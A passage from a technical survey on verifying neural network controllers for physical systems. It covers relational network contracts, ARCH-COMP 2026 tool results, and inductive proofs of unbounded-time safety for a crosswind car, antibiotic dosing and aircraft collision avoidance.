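The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each of d variables has a range of width 2, a uniform grid with spacing h needs (2/h)ᵈ cells. For h = 0.1, that is 20 cells for one variable, 400 for two, 160,000 for four and 64 million for six. A quadrotor with twelve state variables would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ cells.

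An uneven grid needs fewer cells. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) starts with one large cell and splits it only where the network could choose more than one action. Where only one action is possible, the contract for that cell describes the controller exactly. This suits controllers that choose from a short list of actions, such as ACAS Xu, but the output of a continuous controller usually varies within every cell. Even where the contract is exact, the analysis loses precision because it treats every point in a cell as if it moved to the worst cell that any of those points can reach.

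### Passing on a relation

A relational contract can avoid the splitting altogether. Suppose a real network only approximates the formula u = −0.5x, and a network verifier proves that it is never off by more than e:

|u + 0.5x| ≤ e.

The next state is x + u = 0.5x + (u + 0.5x), and therefore

|next x| ≤ 0.5|x| + e.

With e = 0.05, one check of the whole interval gives a bound of 0.55, the same as with twenty cells. Further steps bring the bound down towards 0.1. The interval [−1, 1] does not grow as long as e is at most 0.5, so a rough approximation is enough to prove that the state stays in it. The plant check still does not require examining the network's internals. For a plant with d state variables, a linear contract needs only d coefficients and an error for each control signal.

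Bound propagation already produces contracts of this kind, since it encloses a network's output between two linear functions of the input. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) measured how much it helps to use these functions instead of the output range alone. Their plant was a double integrator, an object whose position and velocity respond to a push, and the controller was a ReLU network with two layers of five neurons. The table gives the results for five steps. The error is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1.

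| What the plant check uses | Splitting of initial states | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output range | none | 0.02 s | 654,556 |
| Tighter output range | none | 0.9 s | 70,218 |
| Linear bounds | none | 0.02 s | 1,590 |
| Linear bounds | 16 cells | 0.3 s | 34 |
| Joint optimisation (semidefinite) | none | 43 s | 207 |
| Joint optimisation (semidefinite) | 16 cells | 670 s | 12 |

The linear bounds reduced the error about 400-fold and took no longer to compute. Spending more time on a tighter range helped much less. With the relation in place, splitting into 16 cells further reduced the error from 1,590 to 34.

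The network in this comparison is tiny, but the method also handles many state variables. Everett and colleagues computed reachable sets for a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state variables in about 25 seconds. Even a grid with two cells per variable would have 2²⁷⁰ cells.

Linear contracts and linear approximations of the plant both become looser as the set of states grows, because they have to hold over the whole set. Looser bounds then make the set larger still. Jafarpour and colleagues tested their methods on a model of a bicycle-like vehicle controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Using only the output range was fastest and least accurate. Keeping the relation between state and control worked best over short periods, but its accuracy then deteriorated, which they attribute to looser bounds on the plant's derivatives.

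### Errors within a step and between steps

A closed-loop analysis can lose precision in two ways. It can lose the dependency of the control signal on the state within a step, as in the one-state loop. It can also add states the system cannot reach, by re-enclosing the reached set in a simpler shape before the next step. The rotating square from the discussion of interface shapes has only the second problem, because it has no controller. Specialists call the accumulation of re-enclosure errors the wrapping effect.

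*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of calculation. A "concrete" calculation encloses the states after one step and starts the next step from that enclosure. A "symbolic" calculation composes several copies of the closed loop into one function and bounds the final state directly, without enclosing the states in between. Symbolic calculation is the counterpart of large-block encoding for programs, and it likewise makes the queries harder.

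### An experiment with joined control steps

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, measured both errors on controllers that steer using camera images. A second network replaces the camera and generates images from the system's state, so the proofs apply only to generated images.

Their first system is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. Its state consists of its distance from the centre line and its heading error, and the controller adjusts the steering once a second. They divided the states into 128 × 128 cells and compared three methods:

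- The baseline, from earlier work, passes only the range of the steering angle to the plant and rounds out to whole cells after every step.
- The one-step method keeps the relation between state and steering angle but still rounds after every step.
- The two-step method also keeps the relation, and joins two control steps before it rounds.

To keep the relation, Cai and colleagues first added the plant to the network as an extra layer and ran α,β-CROWN on the combined network. This failed because the plant's equations contain the tangent of the steering angle. The tangent is infinite at 90 degrees, and the verifier's initial bounds on the angle were loose enough to include 90 degrees. They then analyzed the network exactly with star sets and approximated the plant linearly, with a bound on the approximation error.

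| | Baseline | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable cells after two steps, from one cell | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Reachable cells at convergence | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Total computing time | not reported | 51 hours | 3,955 hours |

The baseline's final set is 175% larger than that of the two-step method. Keeping the relation removed 278 cells, and joining two steps removed another 143. The one-step method also uses a more exact shape within each step, which accounts for some of the 278. Joining two steps multiplied the computing time by almost 80.

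All three methods proved that the aircraft settles near the centre line, so the extra precision was unnecessary there. It mattered in two harder versions of the problem, where the aircraft had to stay within 10 metres of the centre line. With cells twice as long and twice as wide, only the two-step method succeeded. With a less thoroughly trained controller, which steers back to the centre line more slowly, the one-step and two-step methods succeeded and the baseline failed.

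### Braking

The second system is a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's controller sets the braking force 20 times a second, and the car must stop before it reaches the vehicle. The state consists of the distance, up to 60 metres, and the speed, up to 30 metres per second. A 100 × 100 grid divides these states into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 of these cells, which leaves 6,537 that might be safe.

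Analysing one control step at a time, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe, not even the one where the car is 60 metres away and almost stationary. At 0.3 metres per second the car moves only 1.5 centimetres in a control step, but that can take it into the next cell. The analysis must then allow for every position in that cell, some of them up to 60 centimetres closer to the obstacle. Repeating this brings the car all the way to the obstacle in the analysis. Rounding to whole cells also cancels any drop in speed smaller than a cell's speed range.

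Joining two steps was enough to prove the cell safe, probably because the speed then has more time to fall between roundings. In all, joining two steps proved 384 cells safe and joining three proved 2,669, which still left 3,868 inconclusive.

Cai and colleagues then made the controller slower. They also tested a controller that has transformer layers and uses colour images. Its image generator produces 24 times as many output values as the one in the taxiing system.

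| Controller | Rate | Unsafe in simulation | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Inconclusive after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional | 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional | 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer | 10 Hz | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

The slowest controller drives worst, with collisions from 154 more cells than the fastest one, but it is by far the easiest to verify. An engineer who chose the controller with more proved cells would therefore get the one that crashes from more starting points.

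The results depend mainly on how much time passes between roundings. Verification proved 384 cells with two steps at 20 Hz and 390 with one step at 10 Hz, both of which last 0.1 seconds. It proved 2,892 cells with two steps at 10 Hz and 2,859 with one step at 5 Hz, both of which last 0.2 seconds. For the convolutional controller, every increase in this time raised the number of proved cells, which reached 6,035 at 0.6 seconds. This suggests that most of the inconclusive cells at 20 Hz result from the rounding, not from a fault in the controller.

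The kind of network barely affected the number of proofs, but it greatly changed the computing time they required. At 10 Hz, three joined steps took 374 GPU-hours for the convolutional controller and 3,609 for the transformer. Cai and colleagues found it impractical to join more than three steps, because each additional step adds another copy of the image generator, the controller and the plant.

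Some methods avoid these copies. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute exact reachable sets for systems built from recurrent ReLU networks, which have an internal memory. They describe the set of possible pairs of present and next states, so the set includes the relation between the two. They represent it as a hybrid zonotope, in which some factors can take only two values, so one hybrid zonotope can cover many separate pieces. The number of two-valued factors can become too large, so the user can set a limit. The method then approximates the remaining neurons, starting from a ranking of each neuron by the area its triangle relaxation would add.

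### How current tools pass sets across the boundary

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how the four tools that took part that year work. In most of the benchmarks, the plant's state changes continuously, while the controller updates its output at fixed intervals and holds it constant in between. At every update, a tool has to compute a set of control signals from a set of plant states and then combine the two sets again.

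CROWN-Reach extends the methods of α,β-CROWN to closed loops. It bounds the network's output between linear functions of the state, much like the contract |u + 0.5x| ≤ e, and inserts these functions into a Taylor model of the plant. This preserves the control signal's dependence on the state. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the tool splits the set of initial states and analyses the pieces in parallel.

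CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant, so it does not have to convert between kinds of shape at the boundary. Unlike an ordinary zonotope, a polynomial zonotope can include products of its factors, which lets it describe curved sets. States and control signals can depend on the same factors.

JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, so it must convert between them at every control step. Jafarpour and colleagues still count it among the tools that can preserve the interaction between controller and plant, unlike those that pass on only an output range.

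The fourth tool, immrax, comes from the same research group as Jafarpour and colleagues' method and uses that method for some benchmarks. The method builds a larger system whose variables are the lower and upper ends of the intervals for the original state, so one simulated run of the larger system encloses every run of the original. For other benchmarks, immrax moves a polytope along a central path. In both cases, it uses linear bounds on the network.

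The tool immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, with no interval between updates, so it analyzes a slightly different system from the one in the benchmark. Because of this difference, immrax finds a violation in the single-pendulum benchmark, while the three other tools prove that the pendulum meets its specification.

### Results in 2026

The table shows Sasaki and colleagues' reported results, with times in seconds. "3 × 64" means three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. A dash means they give no figure or result.

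| Benchmark | States | Controller | Horizon, control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s, 50 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.5 |
| Cart on a spring, stay in a box | 4 | 3 layers | 20 s, 20 | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | – | proved, 66 |
| Cart on a spring, reach a target (sigmoid) | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s, 10 | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.1 |
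| Cart on a spring, reach a target (tanh) | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s, 10 | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.9 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.1 |
| Unicycle (simple car) | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s, 50 | proved, 8.0 | proved, 11 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (8 cases) | 3, plus last advisory | nine of 5 × 20 | 10 s, 10 | 3 proved, 5 refuted, under 0.3 each | 3 proved, 5 refuted, under 0.4 each | – | 2 proved, 2 refuted, under 0.1 each |
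| Single pendulum | 2 | – | 1 s, 20 | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | refuted, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | – | 1 s, 20 | inconclusive, 5.6 | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | – | 0.4 s, 20 | refuted, 5.6 | refuted, 1.2 | – | refuted, 0.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | – | 2 s, 20 | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | – | refuted, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s, 30 | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | unclear, 0.9 | proved, 7.2 |
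| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s, 50 | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | inconclusive, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s, 40 | inconclusive, 95 | – | – | inconclusive, 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 33 | proved, 7.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | 10 s, 500 | proved for a smaller initial set, 227 | inconclusive, 6.5 | – | – |

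For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as refuted in their table but describe it as verified in their text. They also list an attempt by CROWN-Reach at "Balancing", which is presumably the pole-on-a-cart benchmark.

The competition had 23 instances, counting the eight collision-avoidance cases separately, and CROWN-Reach settled 21 of them. No tool settled the other two, spacecraft docking and the pole on a cart, for the full set of initial states.

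The collision-avoidance proofs are weaker than the specification, which allows the pilot to choose from several accelerations after each advisory. The tools analyzed only a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration and one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, and JuliaReach analyzed only the first case. Neither case covers a pilot who varies the choice from step to step.

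Refuting a specification is easier than proving it. For the airplane, a single run from the highest initial values leaves the permitted region. CORA and JuliaReach then enclose that run in a narrow reachable set, because an ordinary simulation has rounding errors and so cannot prove the violation.

Many of the proofs depend on splitting the initial states. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's initial states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach did not split them. It was inconclusive on the full initial set and succeeded only on a set one hundredth as wide in each of the six variables that could vary. For the cart on a spring that has to stay in a box, JuliaReach needed 240 pieces and CROWN-Reach needed 12. For the same cart with smoother controllers, neither tool needed to split the initial states.

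The controller's training had an even clearer effect. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with whole sets of possible states. CORA proved the set-trained controller correct about 180 times faster than the ordinary one, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for it instead of 640.

The pole on a cart has the most control steps, with an update every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. CORA completed the proof only after shrinking each side of the initial set to 40% of its length, which left less than 3% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high control frequency makes the analyses too loose. The braking experiment supports this explanation, although the tools in the competition do not round to a grid.

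They attribute the failures on spacecraft docking to its specification, which limits the speed by a nonlinear function of the distance. The specification is unlikely to be the whole reason. CORA's reachable set grew out of control over time even though the simulated runs looked stable, so the analysis was already losing precision inside the loop. JuliaReach also proved the same nonlinear specification when it halved the range of initial speeds.

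The competition reused its 2025 benchmarks, and the set of solved instances hardly changed. The main progress was in speed; JuliaReach's time for the "less robust" double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. All the controllers have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, so they are far smaller than the image networks that open-loop verifiers can handle.

Every specification also has a time limit, from 0.4 seconds for one of the double pendulums to 40 seconds for the spacecraft. The cruise-control proof covers only the first five seconds after the car in front brakes, so it does not rule out a collision after that.

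## Network contracts that prove safety for unlimited time

Proving that a controller is safe however long it runs requires an invariant, as in a proof about a program loop. Here the invariant is a set of states, and one step from any state in the set must end in the set.

In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues use this idea to divide the proof in two. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, W a model of the physical world and Φ the safety property. They choose a contract ψ for the network and prove

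ψ(N)  and  for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

The first part is an open-loop question for a network verifier. The second part does not mention the network, so it involves only the kind of mathematics that engineers already use for physical systems. A person proves it in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of the proof. The proof covers every function that meets the contract, including N.

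An inductive proof avoids the growth of errors from step to step because it always starts from the same set, the invariant, whereas a reachable-set calculation starts each step from the enlarged result of the previous one. The invariant may contain states that the system never reaches, and the contract may allow outputs that the network never gives, but this looseness does not accumulate. If there is too much of it, the one-step proof fails. Daggitt and colleagues observe that the reachability tools in ARCH-COMP rarely get beyond a few hundred time steps.

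### A car in a crosswind

The main example is a car driving on a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 at each step, and the car's position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The car must stay within 3 metres of the centre line. Boyer, Green and Moore published the problem in 1990 with a hand-written controller, and Imandra, the maker of an industrial theorem prover, uses a proof of that controller as a tutorial.

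In the neural version, the network receives the current sensor reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. If p is the position, v the sideways velocity and w the wind speed, one step is

new w = w + shift,
new p = p + v + new w,
new v = v + f(x₀, x₁).

The contract is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre line,

|f(x₀, x₁) − (x₁ − 2x₀)| < 1.25.

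*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) proves in the theorem prover Agda that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road forever. The induction can use a single quantity, q = p + v + w, which is where the car will be after the next step if the wind does not change. All three variables start at 0, and the invariant is that q stays between −2 and 2.

Suppose the invariant holds now. The next position is q plus the shift in the wind, so it is less than 3 from the centre line and the car is still on the road. The sensor reading is then within 3.25, and the contract applies. It remains to show that the new q is also between −2 and 2. Since v + new w equals new p − p,

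new q = new p + new v + new w = 2(new p) − p + f(x₀, x₁).

If the sensor were perfect and the network output exactly x₁ − 2x₀, the new q would be 0. Each sensor reading can be wrong by up to 0.25, and the current reading counts twice and the previous one once, so sensor errors add at most 0.75. The network's deviation from x₁ − 2x₀ adds less than 1.25. The total is less than 2, so the invariant holds again.

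The 3 metres on each side of the centre line therefore divide into 1 for the wind, 0.75 for the sensor and 1.25 for the network. With a perfect sensor, the network's tolerance could be 2. With the actual sensor, it cannot exceed 1.25. If it were 1.3, a controller that always output 1.29 more than x₁ − 2x₀ would meet the contract. Two badly timed sensor errors could then bring q to 2.04, and a gust would push the car to 3.04, past the 3-metre limit.

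### Why a range is not enough

For readings between −3.25 and 3.25, x₁ − 2x₀ lies between −9.75 and 9.75. With the tolerance added, the network's output lies between −11 and 11. A contract with only this range would allow a controller that always outputs 4. In still air, that controller gives the car a sideways velocity of 4 after one step, and the car is 4 metres from the centre line after two.

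No contract that limits only the controller's output range can prove this system safe, however precisely a verifier calculates the range, because every range allows a controller whose output never changes. If that constant output is not zero, the car accelerates sideways until it leaves the road, and if it is zero, the wind blows the car off. A range contract could still work in the scalar loop if the verifier split the states into small enough cells.

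The invariant must also be relational, because separate bounds on each variable won't work. *Vehicle* (2022), an earlier paper on the same tool, notes that the wind speed and the car's velocity can grow without limit in this model. After 1,000 steps, the wind speed could be 1,000 and the car's sideways velocity about −1,000. These values nearly cancel in q, which records only the sum of wind speed, velocity and position. A box with separate intervals for wind speed and velocity would have to be infinitely large.

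### One contract in several languages

The contract uses metres, but the network takes inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, so a reading of −3.25 becomes 0.09375 and a reading of 3.25 becomes 0.90625. The network verifier needs the contract in scaled numbers, the theorem prover needs it in metres, and the training software needs it as a loss function, a score that training is meant to reduce. Engineers usually write all three versions by hand and check informally that they agree. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting the two halves of the proof the "embedding gap".

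Their tool, Vehicle, is a small language for writing the contract once, in physical units. Its compiler produces the other versions. For the car, it generates two queries for the verifier Marabou, one for outputs that are too high and one for outputs too low. If neither query has a solution, the network meets the contract.

The theorem prover has no access to the network's weights, so it treats the network as an unknown function and accepts the contract as an axiom or assumption. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file so that the proof stops working if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. By 2026 Vehicle could export contracts to four provers, Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and Daggitt and colleagues had proved the car safe in all of them. The fingerprint check works only in Agda and Rocq. In all four provers, the result still depends on Marabou and the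 Vehicle compiler being correct.

### Dosing an antibiotic

The car moves in discrete steps, which makes the induction short. Daggitt and colleagues also verified a continuously changing system, a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network calculates each dose from the current drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit.

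After each dose, the concentration from that dose rises to a peak and then decays. Daggitt and colleagues require the interval between doses to be at least as long as the time to the peak, so that all earlier doses are already declining when the next one is due. If c is the concentration at that moment, the contract is

c + (peak concentration from the new dose) ≤ limit.

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. Until the next dose, the amount left from earlier doses is at most c and the new dose contributes at most its peak, so the sum stays below the limit. This bound overestimates the true concentration because the old drug keeps decaying while the new dose is absorbed, but the overestimate is safe and does not carry over to the next dose.

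In the version exported to Rocq, the limit is 30 and a dose of size D has a peak of about 0.0415D. At a concentration of 20, the network may therefore give a dose of up to about 240. The chain of tools is longer than for the car:

| Tool | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | translates the contract for the other tools and derives a loss function from it for training |
| Marabou | proves that the trained network meets the contract |
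| Rocq, with the MathComp Analysis library | proves that every network that meets the contract keeps the concentration safe |
| CoqInterval | proves the numerical bounds on the exponentials in the dosing formula |

The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. The network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover to cover a continuous system with a neural controller and no time limit.

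The proof covers only safety. A network that never gave any drug would also meet the contract. The network in the study exists mainly to show that the contract can be met. The car's contract is stricter here, because a controller that never steers violates it.

The contract also leaves no slack at the limit, so if the concentration is exactly 30, the dose must be zero. Because Marabou doesn't handle strict inequalities well, Daggitt and colleagues adapted the specification. In the exported version, the dose only has to be below 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. That condition alone would allow an overshoot of about 0.00004, which is medically trivial, but a proof of the exact limit has to account for it.

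### Deriving the contract from an existing proof

In both examples, people worked out the contract by studying the system. The VerSAILLE method, from Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer's *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), derives a contract automatically from a safety proof for a more general controller.

Differential dynamic logic extends the logic of programs to systems that also follow differential equations. A typical safety statement has the form

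initial conditions → [(controller; plant)*] safe.

The star means any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean that "safe" holds after every possible run. The controller in this statement is a control envelope, which describes all the acceptable actions in each state, rather than a neural network. In Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control example, the envelope always allows full braking, but allows coasting or accelerating only when the distance and speed meet certain conditions.

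Once someone has proved the envelope safe, a tool called ModelPlex converts it into a formula that relates the current state to the controller's next action. The contract for the network is

invariant(x) ⇒ monitor(x, f(x)),

where "monitor" is the ModelPlex formula. In every state of the invariant, the network must choose an action that the envelope allows. If a sound verifier proves this, the network's behaviour is a special case of the envelope's, and the unlimited-time proof carries over.

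Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control proof covers a trip of any length, while the proofs at ARCH-COMP covered five seconds. The results are not directly comparable because the car in front brakes at ARCH-COMP but drives at a constant speed in Teuber and colleagues' example.

### Checking curved conditions

Contracts derived this way are usually too complicated for ordinary network verifiers. A car that approaches another at relative speed v and brakes at rate B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to avoid a collision. The speed is squared, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The contracts also combine many conditions with "and" and "or".

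Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, breaks such a contract into questions that an ordinary verifier can answer:

1. It encloses each curved condition between linear ones.
2. It divides the inputs into regions and collects all the forbidden outputs for each region into one linear query.
3. An existing verifier for ReLU networks searches each region for counterexamples.
4. Around each counterexample, Mosaic finds the region where every neuron stays on or stays off. The network is linear there, so a short formula can replace it.
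5. A general solver checks this formula against the original curved conditions. If the counterexample is false, Mosaic excludes the region and continues.

For example, suppose B is 5 and the distance must be at least v²/10. A simple linear version might require a distance of 250 for all speeds up to 50, and 1,000 for speeds from 50 to 100. A speed of 40 with a distance of 200 violates the linear version, although the real requirement is only 160. The exact check in step 5 shows that this is a false alarm.

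The loop resembles predicate refinement in program verification, but it always ends because a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions. Mosaic is therefore sound and complete for polynomial conditions. The grouping in step 2 speeds up verification by reducing the number of queries. In the collision-avoidance study, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while a straightforward expansion of the contract could have produced up to 39 trillion.

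### Collision avoidance without a time limit

Teuber and colleagues' main test was on a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, and each has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The envelope came from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues, who had proved it safe. The analysis covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet and times of 6 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, with the other aircraft in level flight.

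| Previous advisory | Verdict | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | proved | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | proved | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | refuted | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | refuted | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | refuted | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | refuted | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | refuted | 3.66 | 5,259 |
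| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | refuted | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The longer times are for finding every counterexample region; the first one always appeared within an hour and a half. In one case, a network's advisory switched from a climb to a steep descent, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

The proof for the "do not climb" network needed the exact, complete check because the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples. The two proofs do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search with the other aircraft climbing or descending found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

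On cruise control, the method took 47 to 300 seconds to prove a network safe or list all its counterexamples. The largest networks in the study had 270 ReLU neurons, which is small compared with image classifiers, but Teuber and colleagues report that earlier work on unlimited-time safety in similar settings had used networks of at most 30.

With VerSAILLE, Teuber and colleagues could handle polynomial contracts, but they did the final step, joining their two proofs, on paper. Vehicle does this step inside a theorem prover. Its language can express nonlinear contracts, but as of 2026 the solvers that handle such contracts did not yet support the standard query format that Vehicle needs.

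### One stretch of track at a time

A system may also be too complicated for a single invariant. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) divided a driving task into modes and gave each mode a precondition and a postcondition, as in a Hoare triple. A simulated model racing car had to drive through corridors without hitting the walls, which it sensed with 21 laser beams.

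Every track consisted of five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. For each kind, the verifier had to prove that a car starting in any state that meets the precondition reaches the postcondition without crashing. Each postcondition also had to guarantee the precondition of every segment that might follow. Together, these proofs show that the car can complete any sequence of the five kinds of segment. Unlike the drug-dosing contract, this one also guarantees progress.

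The verifier computes reachable sets within each segment, and its errors grow as usual. But the next segment starts from its own fixed precondition, so the errors do not carry over.

Ivanov and colleagues trained a small network for each kind of turn and another to recognise which segment the car was in. An algorithm then proposed the preconditions and postconditions as boxes. It simulated the car from one box to the next, enlarged the next box if a run ended outside it, and failed if a box would have to include a state that led to a crash. If the algorithm or the final verification failed, they retrained the controllers with a different reward function or changed the initial boxes. They needed three or four attempts.

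Dividing the task also made training easier. Single networks with up to 256 neurons per layer never completed a lap of the test track, while the combination of small controllers did.

Verifying the four turns took about 36,500 hours. Although the precondition required the car to be within a strip 8 centimetres wide and to point almost straight ahead, Ivanov and colleagues had to split each turn into 1,000 cases, which took between 6 and 12 hours each on average. The networks accounted for only about 5% of the total time. Most of the rest probably came from the car's motion and the laser beams, since a beam that could hit either of two walls creates a separate case.

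### Invariants that are learned

The invariant itself can also come from training. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 in every initial state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B = 0, the system's motion makes B decrease.

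The system starts where B is at most 0, and it would have to cross the boundary B = 0 to reach an unsafe state. The third condition rules this out, so the states with B ≤ 0 form an invariant. For example, suppose a cart's position x changes at the rate −0.5x, and the cart starts within 0.5 of the centre and must stay within 1.5. The function B = x² − 1 meets the first two conditions. B is 0 when x is 1 or −1, and at both points it changes at the rate 2x · (−0.5x) = −1, so the third condition holds too.

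Zhao and colleagues train two networks together, one for the controller and one for the barrier function B. The loss function penalises every sampled state that violates a condition. Because training uses only samples, a solver must then check the conditions for all states. In their first example, a car following a line, the controller has 5 hidden neurons and the barrier network has 10. They found that controllers trained this way usually stayed within the safety limits but could perform poorly in other ways, such as stability, so they added further terms to the loss.

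A Lyapunov function is a similar certificate for stability. It is zero at the system's rest point and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves. The system therefore settles at the rest point, and for any number c, the states where the function is at most c form an invariant.

Two of the 2026 VNN-COMP benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU and cersyve, involve checking such certificates for small networks, and α,β-CROWN settled all 92 instances. It refuted 18 of them, but refuting a certificate does not prove that the controller is unsafe, since a different certificate might work for the same controller.

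Daggitt and colleagues criticise learned certificates because they make the safety argument depend mainly on a neural network that people can't interpret and that is "itself unverified". The second objection is too broad. Some researchers skip the verification, as Teuber and colleagues also point out, but Zhao and colleagues check the trained certificate with a solver. If the check succeeds, the proof is valid even if nobody understands the function B. Opacity is more of a problem when the check fails, because an engineer can't easily see how to repair the certificate.

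### Who supplies the contract

The difficult step differs between methods. For the crosswind car, a person finds both the invariant and the contract. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues say that this usually takes deep expertise in the application but no new methods, because people have decomposed proofs about ordinary systems for decades. Ivanov and colleagues are less optimistic. They compare finding a suitable network contract to finding a loop invariant and consider it a serious limit on this kind of proof.

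VerSAILLE derives the contract automatically, but someone still has to prove an envelope safe. The method suits fields such as collision avoidance, where control engineers have already published such proofs. Learned boxes and barriers require the least expertise, but they also provide the least help to someone deciding whether the model and the specification are right.

The contract has to be strong enough to prove the system safe and weak enough for a real network to satisfy. Vehicle and Zhao and colleagues' method both train the network on the contract itself, which helps the network satisfy it but does not guarantee that it will, so the network must still be verified. Teuber and colleagues report that the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

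### When a safe controller breaks its contract

The two-part proof requires only that the contract be sufficient for safety. A network can violate the contract and still be safe.

Suppose the output of a network for the crosswind car is always within 0.5 of x₁ − 2x₀ when both readings are within 2.5, but is far from it otherwise. The network fails the original contract, which covers readings up to 3.25. The same induction still shows that q never exceeds 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, so the car stays within 2.25 metres of the centre line and no reading ever exceeds 2.5. The network is safe because its output is far from x₁ − 2x₀ only at readings it never receives.

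Changing the contract fixes this. For any tolerance t up to 1.25, a contract that covers readings up to 2 + t is sufficient. A larger tolerance lets the car drift further, so the network has to behave well over a wider range. Neither the original contract nor the one with t = 0.5 implies the other. A verifier can try several values of t without changing the network.

Ivanov and colleagues had the same problem on straight segments, which need an invariant because they can be any length. Their controller was good, but it violated the obvious invariant. If the car was at the edge of the permitted strip and pointed slightly outwards, it left the strip at the next step before the controller steered it back. They replaced the invariant with a weaker condition that lets the car leave a small set of states if it always returns within a fixed number of steps and stays in a larger safe set in the meantime.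 The controller met this condition, and the proof succeeded.

A controller can be unsafe even if it performs well and its contract looks strict. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing winds, and it did very well in simulation. Verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts. Mosaic can produce an exact list of the failing regions, which an engineer can use to retrain the network there or to hand control to a simpler fallback controller in those states.

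## Camera-based controllers, where the input has no exact specification

The network contracts in the previous section start from numbers with a physical meaning, such as a position reading that is off by at most 0.25 metres. A camera supplies pixels, which depend on the light, the weather and marks on the ground as well as the position, and no formula describes every image that could result. Even for a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels, a precondition would have to specify which combinations of 128 pixel values look like a runway.

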